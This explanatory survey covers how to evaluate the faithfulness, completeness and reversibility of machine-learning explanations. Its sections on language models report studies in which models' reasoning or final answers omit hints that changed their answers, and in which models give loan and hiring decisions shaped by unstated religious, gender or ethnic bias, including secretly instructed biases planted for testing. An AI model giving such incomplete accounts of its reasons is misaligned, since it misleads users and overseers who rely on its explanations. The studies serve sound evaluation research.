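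$$\text{precision} = \frac{|H \cap T|}{|H|} = \frac{15}{25} = 0.60 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|H \cap T|}{|T|} = \frac{15}{20} = 0.75$$

$$\text{intersection over union} = \frac{|H \cap T|}{|H \cup T|} = \frac{15}{30} = 0.50$$

Precision is close to correctness, since it drops when the explanation includes readings that played no part. Recall is close to completeness. Intersection over union drops both when the explanation includes irrelevant readings and when it misses relevant ones, so you can't tell from a score of 0.50 alone which fault the explanation has. Another measure, the pointing game, checks only whether the reading ranked most important lies in the true region, so an explanation can get a full score from one lucky reading.

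All of this assumes that the network uses the bump. Researchers commonly infer this from high accuracy, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that accuracy doesn't guarantee it. For example, the program that generated the data might also have made class A series start slightly higher without anyone noticing. A network could then classify every series correctly from the first ten readings. An explanation that highlighted those readings would be correct but score 0, and one that highlighted the bump would be wrong but score 1. LIME's discovery about the word "Posting" would also fail this kind of test if the answer key contained only words about religion.

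Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025) criticise both this approach and tests that depend on the model's sensitivity to important inputs, and propose a method that needs no ground truth. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), they consider sets of models that perform about equally well, where explanations can help someone choose which to deploy. For example, a bank might have two equally accurate loan models, only one of which relies on the applicant's address. Judging both models' explanations against the same ideal explanation would hide this difference from the bank.

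Researchers can avoid this problem by building the model as well as the data. If they write a formula and use it as the model, they know exactly how it produces its outputs. But the formula is much simpler than the systems people want explained, so success shows only that a method can explain models of that kind. Failure is more informative, because people have little reason to trust a method on a neural network if it cannot explain a known formula.

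### Agreement between a stand-in and the original

When the explanation is itself a small model, as with LIME or a set of extracted rules, a program can run it beside the original and count how often they agree:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

where $g$ is the stand-in, $f$ the original, and the bracket counts 1 for each match. (If the outputs are probabilities, researchers average the size of the differences instead.) Say the bank's model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants. A stand-in that refuses anyone with more than one missed payment catches 80 of those 100, and wrongly refuses 20 of the other 900. The two models agree on 960 applicants, or 96 per cent.

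That is less impressive than it sounds, because a stand-in that approved everybody would agree on 90 per cent of cases and explain none of the refusals. Reporting agreement separately for refusals helps, because the first stand-in agrees on 80 per cent of them and the second on none.

A stand-in can also agree closely with a model while relying on different information. If people in certain postcodes tend to miss payments, a model that relies on postcodes and a stand-in that relies on missed payments will usually give the same verdict. They will disagree about an applicant who has missed no payments but lives in one of those postcodes. If the test inputs include few such applicants, the stand-in will score highly even though the explanation it gives the bank leaves out the postcode. The choice of test inputs therefore matters at least as much as the formula. LIME's random deletions again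 create unnatural inputs.

Comparing published fidelity scores is also risky because researchers define the term inconsistently, as Velmurugan and colleagues found. Some use "fidelity" to mean truthfulness and coverage together, and others use it to mean something closer to coverage alone.

Still, a high score on well-chosen inputs shows that people can use the stand-in to predict the original on inputs of that kind. That may be enough for a loan adviser who wants to know which applications are likely to succeed, but a regulator who wants to know whether the address influenced a decision needs more.

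### Do language models state their real reasons?

A language model's explanation of its own answer has no scores to rank and no outputs to compare. One way around this is to ask the model for an explanation that can be tested. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) tests three forms: a list of the words that determined the answer, a copy of the text with those words blanked out, and an edited text that should get a different answer. A program feeds the altered text back to the model and checks whether the answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) adds a check that the edit is small, since rewriting the whole text would change almost any answer. It also measures whether the edits fall on words that people had marked as evidence, much as the ERASER benchmark does for feature attributions.

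To test explanations written in free prose, researchers change the input themselves. In a test that Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, a program inserts a word into a question, checks whether the answer changes, and then looks for the word in the new explanation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a 72-billion-parameter model. The model read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and had to decide whether it followed that the man was outdoors. It gave a probability of 99.8 per cent to the answer that the text did not settle the matter. After the program changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave 93.8 per cent to "yes". It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and did not mention "greyish".

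The stated reason may well be true, but the test has detected an omission. An omission, like the missing folder sizes in the email example, can count against completeness as well as correctness.

The original score is the share of influential words that the explanations mention. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Their alternative, the phi-CCT, is the correlation between influence and mention over all insertions, whether or not they changed the answer. Suppose a program makes 100 insertions, with these results:

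| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation does not |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed the answer | 15 | 5 |
| Word did not change it | 20 | 60 |

The original score is 15/20, or 0.75. The correlation is

$$\frac{15 \times 60 - 20 \times 5}{\sqrt{35 \times 65 \times 20 \times 80}} \approx 0.42$$

A model that mentioned every word would show no correlation. But Siegel and colleagues also found that the correlation depends on how often insertions change the answer. If only 2 per cent did, and the model mentioned influential and harmless words at the same rates as before, the score would fall from 0.42 to 0.16, even though the explanations would be no worse. So, as a third measure, they propose asking the model for explanations at several levels of detail and plotting the share of influential words mentioned against the share of harmless ones. The area under the curve is 0.5 for explanations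 that carry no information about influence, and it does not depend on how many insertions changed the answer.

Across 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, larger and more capable models did better on all of these measures.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) then used agreement between influence and mention as a training reward. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the phi-CCT on new questions rose from around zero to between 0.40 and 0.66, depending on the model and on whether the insertion was a random word or a remark such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned this quite well but still left the influential words out of their explanations, so detecting an influence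 and reporting it seem to be separate skills.

It is harder to say how much more truthful the explanations became. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions mattered, and they acknowledge that the models' decisions may have shifted towards those labels. Training on random words carried over only weakly to remarks about teachers, with a score of 0.18 in one model and no comparable effect in the other. Their program looked only for the inserted word and its grammatical variants, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

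### Hints and the reasoning that leaves them out

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether that reasoning mentions hints that changed the answer. Twelve models with publicly available weights answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested, and then calculated

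$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced cases}}$$

There were 10,276 influenced cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young used two automatic judges. One was a language model that decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale phrases, counted any match as acknowledgement, and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

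| Hint | Language model as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The first judge rated 69.7 per cent of all cases faithful, and the second rated 82.6 per cent. The judges also ranked the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B seventh under one and first under the other. They disagreed over cases such as the professor's opinion because models often mentioned the professor, which satisfied the phrase search, without presenting the opinion as their reason. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at 39 per cent, while Young got 74.8. Young attributes the higher figure to blunter hints, possible changes to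 the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The measured rate therefore depends on the test and the judge as well as the model. In individual cases, the test can still show that a particular hint very likely changed an answer and that the reasoning left it out.

Whether a user learns about the hint also depends on which text they see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

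*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates two further questions about written reasoning: whether it contains enough to produce the answer, and whether the model actually used it. A model might write a flawless derivation but take its answer straight from the question. Researchers test for this by cutting the reasoning short or editing a step and checking whether the answer changes, though according to the paper, such tests, like those that use hints, have to be redesigned for each setting. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the possibility that asking for an explanation changes the decision. The explanation might then correctly describe the decision the model made when asked to explain, but not the one it would have made otherwise.

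### Tests closer to real decisions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tests for unstated bias by changing details that real loan applications contain, rather than adding a hint from a Stanford professor, which few applications would include. Its program has a language model read a few applications and suggest attributes that might affect the decision. The program then produces two versions of each application that differ in one attribute, and counts how often the decision flips in each direction. If flips in one direction are significantly more common, and the reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30 per cent of flipped cases, the program reports an unstated bias.

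In one case the program varied a sentence about religion in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where changing the sentence changed its decision. In the example Arcuschin and colleagues print, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found unstated effects of gender and ethnicity in most of them. They also found unstated effects that nobody had been looking for, such as a preference for formal writing.

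They also tested the program on biases they had planted. In 80 test cases, they instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain attributes, either openly or secretly. The program found 85 per cent of the secret biases and correctly ignored all the open ones. Like the sensor readings, this test relies on synthetic ground truth, and it has the same limit, because a bias that follows from an instruction may be easier or harder to detect than one acquired in training. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states more generally that faithfulness has no directly observable gold standard, and that researchers' substitutes for one hold under specific protocols.

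The method has two limitations. An edit may change more than the intended attribute, and a quality check removed 42 per cent of the candidates for reasons like this. Each version of an application also gets only one response, so a single flip could be chance. The evidence comes from the imbalance over thousands of applications, so the method can show that a model's explanations generally leave religion out, but it can't prove that any one applicant received a false explanation.

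Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object to hint tests on the ground that they work only while models fall for hints, and fewer models do as they improve. (In Young's experiment, average rates of influence still ran from 20 to 45 per cent.) They also object to random insertions, because the resulting text is often irrelevant or incoherent. Their own test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, with other language models making the predictions. A predictor sees the model's answer for one patient, say, and has to predict its answer for another whose record differs in at most two respects. It does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

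$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{with}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{accuracy}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. The second patient comes from the same real dataset, which avoids the problem of unnatural inputs.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 11 to 36.5 per cent. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to carry straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

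Mayne and colleagues tested whether a good score means that the model reported its own reasons. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3 points for the other families. They take this drop, which was consistent across all five families, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the drop is small, and an outside model that had seen only the question and the answer could provide about nine tenths of the benefit. Its explanation may still be correct in Singh and colleagues' sense, since it describes how the original model behaves, but most of the score could have come from a good guess.

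## Can completeness be measured without people?

A correct explanation can leave out most of what determined an output. Measuring how much is missing requires a definition of completeness, and researchers have used different ones. A complete explanation might describe the entire system, account for the full size of a change in the output, or give enough information to determine the output. These definitions need different tests, and an explanation can pass one and fail another. Singh and colleagues instead measure the share of outputs a method can explain at all, which describes the method rather than any one explanation.

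### Counting kinds of information

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, define completeness as the extent to which an explanation describes all of the underlying system. They call this "the whole truth", and soundness "nothing but the truth". To vary completeness in their experiment with a music recommender, they used the list by Lim and Dey that the later paper on EluciDebug also recommends. For a bank's loan model, the main types of information on it might look like this:

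| Type | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What information can the system use? | The twelve answers on the form |
| Model | How does it work in general? | It compares applicants with past borrowers |
| Why | Why did it give this output? | Missed payments made refusal more likely |
| Certainty | How sure is it? | 90 per cent |
| What if | What would happen if something changed? | Without the missed payments, 50 per cent |

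A program can check off these types of information if the explanations follow a template. Ticks don't show how much an explanation covers within each type, so Kulesza and colleagues varied that as well. Their system recommended music partly from the habits of the 15 listeners whose tastes were closest to the user's, and the explanations showed 5, 10 or all 15 of these listeners. A program can calculate the percentage shown because the system's records contain the full list.

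However, the percentage depends on which list the program uses. The same system picked songs with 100 decision trees, and the fullest explanation of a song showed only four of them, so it covered every listener and every input but only 4 per cent of the trees. Another version of the explanation kept all the types of information but replaced the trees with a rule about a single feature of the song. Kulesza and colleagues still classed this version as highly complete, which fits their definition because they scored truthfulness separately.

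### Attributions that add up

For feature attributions, completeness is usually a matter of arithmetic. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the model's output for the real input $x$ with its output for a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The scores $\phi_i$ of the $n$ features have to add up to the difference:

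$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

In the loan refusal from the deletion test, the model gave a 0.90 probability of refusal, which fell to 0.30 with missed payments, debts and income all hidden. The three scores therefore have to add up to 0.60. If the features act independently, the right scores are 0.40 for missed payments, 0.15 for debts and 0.05 for income.

Two well-known kinds of attribution guarantee this sum. One is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. A program starts from the baseline, puts in the applicant's real values one feature at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's contributions. In any one order, the changes add up to the difference between the baseline output and the real one, so the averages do too.

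Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, changes all the features together. It moves from the baseline to the real input along a straight line and credits each feature with its part in the change along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice a program approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough to come within 5 per cent, and they advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. This is a completeness test that needs nobody but the programmer. It is also a weak one, because it checks only the total:

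| Attribution | Missed payments | Debts | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Two scores swapped | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Equal shares | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The swapped version passes, although an applicant reading it would conclude that income was the main problem. An attribution that gave the whole 0.60 to the applicant's surname would also pass, even if the model never used the surname. Sundararajan and colleagues separately require that a feature with no effect on the model's output score zero, which rules out giving credit to an unused surname.

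More than one answer can satisfy even the further requirements. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two limits, £1,000 based on income and £3,000 based on savings, and the baseline for both is zero. Integrated gradients credits the whole £1,000 loan to the income limit because it is the smaller one. Shapley values credit £500 to each limit because the loan stays at zero until both are above zero. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function, though not the bank example, and admit that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

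The choice of baseline also matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, $f = x_1x_2$, with both equal to 1. If the baseline sets both features to 0, integrated gradients gives each half the credit. If the baseline already has the first feature at 1, the second gets all the credit. Both attributions correctly sum to the change in output from the baseline, and neither is a mistake, since they compare the same output with different baselines.

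### What a correct total doesn't tell the reader

The model discussed earlier gives a 0.90 probability of refusal to anyone with missed payments or high debts, and 0.30 to everyone else. For an applicant with both, the Shapley values are 0.30 for missed payments, 0.30 for debts and zero for income. The values add up correctly and are assigned to the right features. But an applicant might reasonably conclude that paying off the debts would cut the probability of refusal to 0.60, when it would stay at 0.90.

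Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for model classes about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, nobody can use the scores from certain attribution methods to do reliably better than guessing about how the model behaves near a given input. The result covers every method that is linear and also complete in the sense of adding up. Linearity here means that if a model just adds together separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Shapley-based attributions and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

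A model whose only feature is income shows why. Suppose the probability of approval is 0.20 at a baseline income of £20,000 and 0.70 at the applicant's income of £40,000. The sum rule then forces income's score to be 0.50, whatever the model does at other incomes. In one model, the probability of approval may keep rising above £40,000, while in another it may have peaked at £35,000 and already be falling. The applicant gets the same explanation from both, but a pay rise would help under the first model and hurt under the second. If the probability were 0.70 at both incomes, income would score zero even if a small pay rise changed the decision.

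People do draw this sort of conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trials study in which researchers inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

The theorem concerns the worst case, because it requires a way of reading the scores to work for every model in the class. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear. But Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets and found that the methods can fail there too. They attribute part of the problem to the sum rule itself, because the total it sets for the scores is meaningful but doesn't answer the user's question.

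### Factors that settle the output

An explanation can also be complete in the sense that the factors it names are enough to fix the output. To test this, a program keeps the named features $r$ at the applicant's values, replaces all the others with values $z$ from some range of possible applicants, and counts how often the decision stays the same:

$$\text{share settled} = \Pr_z\big[f(x_r, z_{\bar r}) = f(x)\big]$$

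This is stricter than the sufficiency measure for feature attributions, which hides the other features in one way instead of trying many values for them.

Suppose the same loan model refuses anyone whose probability of refusal is above 0.50, and the form has only three yes-or-no questions, about missed payments, high debts and low income. There are then eight possible kinds of applicant, and the model refuses six of them.

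| Features the explanation names | Combinations of the others | Still refused | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Debts | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Income | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| None | 8 | 6 | 75% |

Missed payments alone determine the decision, and so do high debts. Naming income scores fairly well, but only as well as naming nothing. The scores also depend on where the replacement values come from. If the program draws them from real applicants, and only one in ten of those applicants has missed payments or high debts, then naming nothing scores 10 per cent.

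"You were refused because you missed payments" is therefore complete in this sense, although it leaves out the debts, which would have led to refusal on their own. Someone who wants to know whether the refusal was justified under the bank's rules may need only one sufficient reason, but someone who plans to apply again needs to know about both the missed payments and the debts.

A program can try every combination of answers on a form with three questions, but it has to sample when the form is long. A single combination that reverses the decision proves that the named factors are not sufficient. If 1,000 random draws all leave the decision unchanged, the true share of exceptions is very probably below 0.3 per cent, though it may not be zero. An explanation that named every answer on the form would always pass, so the test also needs a limit on the explanation's length.

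### Why full coverage has no natural end

Even an explanation that is enough to determine a model's output leaves questions open. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant because of missed payments. It gives missed payments heavy weight because past borrowers who missed them often failed to repay. Those borrowers were in its training data because the bank had approved them under an earlier policy, and one could then ask why the bank had that policy.

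Korman and Khemlani note in *How people detect incomplete explanations* that some philosophers of science consider the idea of a complete explanation nonsensical. Carl Hempel called it "self-defeating" because anything to be explained can have infinitely many aspects. Completeness then couldn't be measured as a percentage of the full causal story, since there would be no finite total to divide by.

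Yet people readily judge some explanations more complete than others. Korman and Khemlani propose that an explanation seems complete when readers can picture it as a single sequence of events, and incomplete when they have to keep separate possibilities in mind. In two experiments, participants played teachers marking students' explanations of invented things, such as a factory device called a Zindo. One explanation was that releasing a valve causes the Zindo to engage a pump, and that engaging a pump causes it to narrow an aperture. Participants rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete).

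| Form of the explanation | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| A causes C | 2.71 | not included |

The theory had not predicted the low rating for a single link, but chains did better than the other two-part explanations both times. Since the device was imaginary, participants could not have known of a real cause that was missing, so they must have responded largely to the explanations' form.

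That could be a problem for explanations of AI systems. "Your missed payments and your debts each made refusal more likely" gives two causes of one effect. "Your missed payments lowered your credit score, and the low score led to refusal" gives a chain. Readers might well find the chain more complete, even if debts also mattered and the chain omits them. This is a guess, because the experiments didn't involve AI systems, but it is a reason not to use readers' impressions to measure coverage.

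### What readers add for themselves

Readers also fill gaps without noticing them. In the music study, all 17 participants received a full list of the song features that the recommender could use, yet each assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One had read the list several times before asking whether the computer took lyrics into account. Participants also rated how accurate and how complete their explanations were. The two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, even among people whose explanations Kulesza and colleagues had made much less accurate than complete, or the reverse.

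A larger study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), gave 200 people explanations and asked what these conveyed and what they left unspecified. People were especially likely to misread the explanations that were easiest to understand, because they inferred things those explanations didn't cover. They also tended to be overconfident when they misread one.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a misreading might arise. A feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, and the patient concludes that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual explanation recommends lower blood pressure and more exercise, and the patient concludes that these matter most. Neither explanation contains a false statement, but in each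 case the patient draws a conclusion about something that only the other explanation covers.

An explanation could list everything it leaves out, but Xuan and colleagues consider this impractical and likely to overwhelm people. They suggest pairing explanations that make up for each other's gaps, and propose scoring a second explanation $Y$ by the information it adds to a first explanation $X$:

$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

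$I(X;Y)$ is the information that $X$ and $Y$ share. $H(Y)$ is the amount of intelligible information in $Y$, which Xuan and colleagues suggest estimating from measures such as the number of features and the length of the explanation. A program can count those, but whether information is intelligible depends on the reader, and Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested the pairs on readers.

### Complete for which question?

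A computer can check whether attributions add up, check whether named factors determine an output, and calculate how much of a list an explanation covers. But somebody must first choose the baseline for the attributions, the range of alternatives for the factors, and the list. The computer cannot check whether these choices are right, because that depends on what the explanation is for.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task concretely first, and they report that running the model many times can then work better than many complex attribution methods. An applicant who wants to know whether a pay rise would help needs the model's decisions at several higher incomes. A regulator who wants to know whether the address matters needs decisions on many applications with only the address changed. A program can run either test and check that the explanation includes the result. It is harder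 for a program to check whether an explanation also has to warn readers against a particular wrong conclusion, because someone first has to find out which wrong conclusions readers draw.

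## Can incrementalism and reversibility be tested without people?

A program can test an undo button by recording a system's predictions and explanations, making a correction, undoing it and comparing the results with the record. To test incrementalism, it can make a small correction and check that the system correctly reports every resulting change and its size. How hard these tests are to pass depends mostly on where the system stores what it learns from a correction.

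### Undo in naive Bayes

The program needs a measure of how far apart two states of a system are. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, use one that would also suit an undo button. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model that has already learned from it. With $m$ test inputs, the distance is

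$$d(\theta_u, \theta_r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|\mathrm{Pred}(\theta_u, x_i) - \mathrm{Pred}(\theta_r, x_i)\big\|^2$$

where $\theta_u$ is the model after the removal and $\theta_r$ is the model it ought to match. A distance of zero means that the two make identical predictions on the test inputs.

For an undo button, $\theta_r$ is either a copy saved just before the correction or a model that never received the correction but has learned everything else since. In the email example, giving "Stanley" more weight raised a message's probability of being about hockey from 57 to 65 per cent. Suppose the user then files another hockey message, which contains "Stanley" once and no other word from the vocabulary, and only afterwards undoes the correction. Loading the saved copy brings back 57 per cent but loses the new message. Resetting only the smoothing value gives

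$$\frac{1+4}{10+21}\times\frac{6}{21} \;:\; \frac{1}{30}\times\frac{15}{21} \;\approx\; 66 : 34$$

The program would have reached the same 66 per cent if the user had never adjusted the word. Naive Bayes keeps its word counts apart from the user's settings, and the order in which they arrived doesn't matter, so both kinds of undo are exact. A thorough script would make a long random series of changes and then undo them all.

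The comparison should include explanations, because the predictions could return to their old values while the screen still shows the raised bar for "Stanley". Some explanation methods, such as LIME, use random samples, so they can explain the same prediction differently each time. Teso and Kersting, in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), ran LIME ten times per prediction and kept the parts it picked most often. A program has to measure this variation first, or it will count the variation as a fault in the undo button.

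### Checking reports of change

A program can check EluciDebug's arrows and notices by calculating every message's probability before and after a correction, then counting how many of the real changes the system reported and how many of the reports gave the right size. The wording of the notices also matters. If confidence rises from 57 to 65 per cent, a notice that it "increased by 8%" is true only if "8%" means percentage points, because the relative increase is 14 per cent.

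The program also needs a definition of what counts as a change. The correction to "Stanley" shifts many unrelated messages by a fraction of a point. In a mailbox of over a thousand messages, reporting all these shifts would cover the screen in arrows. A designer can set a cut-off, and a program can check that the system applies it consistently, but it can't check whether half a point matters to the user.

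Leaving out the side effects also causes problems. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues describe an earlier study of a naive Bayes text classifier whose users had trouble understanding how a change to one word altered predictions for seemingly unrelated items.

### Correcting a neural network through its explanations

A neural network has no single number that a user could raise to make "Stanley" count for more, so corrections usually have to go through training. Teso and Kersting proposed a framework for this, explanatory interactive learning, and a method that implements it, CAIPI.

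CAIPI's model picks an example it is unsure about, predicts the label and explains the prediction. The user supplies the right label if the prediction is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation shows that the model relied on something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant part. CAIPI then copies the example several times, alters the marked part in each copy but keeps the label, adds the copies to the training data and retrains the model. The marked part becomes a poor predictor of the label because it now varies while the label stays the same.

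Teso and Kersting tested these corrections on 70,000 small pictures of clothing and other fashion items in ten categories. Each picture had a 4-by-4-pixel patch in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the patch depended on the category, and in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, a network got 97.8 per cent of the training pictures right but only 48.2 per cent of the test pictures, because it had learned to use the patch. Adding one altered copy of every training picture raised test accuracy to 82.1 per cent, and adding five raised it to 85.8 per cent.

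A simple script simulated the user, so no person took part. The script knew where the patch was, so its feedback was always correct and complete. It also gave feedback on every training picture, which is far more than a real user would do.

In another experiment, two rules fitted all the labels equally well, and the script's corrections favoured one of them. A classifier designed to rely on few features moved towards that rule, but a similar classifier not designed this way hardly changed. Someone using the second classifier could have made many corrections, and an accurate change report would have shown almost no effect.

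### Bad feedback

Real users make mistakes. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) tested how such mistakes affect six methods of learning from corrected explanations, again with simulated feedback. One dataset contained handwritten digits with a grey square in a corner, whose shade indicated the digit during training. Correct feedback marked the whole square, incomplete feedback marked its top half, and arbitrary feedback marked a patch that touched neither the digit nor the square.

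Without feedback, the network got 78.9 per cent of the test pictures right. These are the changes in percentage points for four of the methods:

| Method | Arbitrary | Incomplete | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies, as in CAIPI | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 |
| RRR, which penalises reliance on the marked area | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 |
| RBR, a version of RRR with another explanation method | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 |
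| CDEP, which also uses a penalty | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 |

Incomplete feedback worked nearly as well as correct feedback for most methods. It helped CAIPI's approach much less because the copies still contained half of the square. Arbitrary feedback carries no useful information, so it should barely change accuracy, but it ruined RBR's results and helped CDEP almost as much as correct feedback did. Friedrich and colleagues think CDEP probably fails this sanity check, and they worry about methods that improve a model regardless of the user's feedback.

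The result also matters for incrementalism. If a system built on CDEP reported "Your correction raised accuracy by 18 points", the figure would be right, but a meaningless correction would have raised it nearly as much. A program checking such a report has to compare the effect of the real correction with that of a sham one.

It is harder still to check a report about the network's reasoning, because the report depends on an explanation method. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the grey square different methods highlighted, before and after correction with RRR:

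| Explanation method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients, which RRR uses in training | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| GradCAM | 38.7% | 13.3% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% |

RRR trains the network to have small input gradients in the marked area. A change report based on those gradients would indicate that the network no longer used the square, while one based on LIME would indicate that it still did. The explanations alone don't show which is right, but LIME may well be the misleading one, since the corrected network's test accuracy of 98.8 per cent matched that of a network trained without the squares.

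Timing is another problem. When Friedrich and colleagues applied RRR to a network that had already learned to rely on the squares, accuracy dropped before it rose sharply. A user who saw a truthful report of the drop might well have undone a correction that was about to work.

### Removing one correction later

The simplest way to undo a correction to a neural network is to load a copy saved beforehand. This is exact, but it discards everything the network has learned since. Retraining without the correction keeps the later learning, but it can take as long as the original training. Training runs also vary randomly, so even a successful undo may not bring the distance to zero. Quicker methods are usually approximate. Since CAIPI turns corrections into training data, removing a correction's effect from its model is a case of machine unlearning.

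Yu and colleagues studied unlearning methods that use only the data to be forgotten, such as gradient ascent, which adjusts the model to do worse on that data. For a simplified linear model, they prove that two copies trained on the same datasets in different orders move further apart as gradient ascent continues, so at least one must eventually differ from the model that never saw the forgotten data. Whether this procedure undoes a correction can therefore depend on what the system learned before and after it.

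They found the same dependence on order in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model learned from the same four datasets, and only the position of the dataset to be forgotten varied. After identical unlearning, the loss of accuracy on maths problems varied by over 20 per cent between orders. Forgetting was generally slowest when the unwanted data had come last. This limits unlearning as an undo button, because people probably most often want to undo their latest change, though restoring a saved copy of the model would handle that case. The findings don't cover methods that also use the data to be kept, or that prepare for removal during training.

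Research on model editing, which alters a language model's weights to change particular facts, also suggests that edits can be undone only approximately. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), removing 10 per cent of the weights in the edited layer of GPT-2 XL reversed 83 per cent of edits made with one technique, and the model's top prediction matched the original model's in 78 per cent of cases. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses a different reversal method and also reports that recovering all the original outputs "remains challenging". Undoing some edits while keeping others involves a further trade-off. In one test in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), agreement with the intended behaviour was 96 per cent for edits to be reversed but 74 per cent for edits to be kept.

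A correction is much easier to remove if it never enters the weights. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, list systems that apply users' edits after the model produces its output. Deleting such an edit restores the model's own output without undoing what the model has learned since, even in a neural network. They also conclude that no general method yet satisfies all the principles behind EluciDebug.

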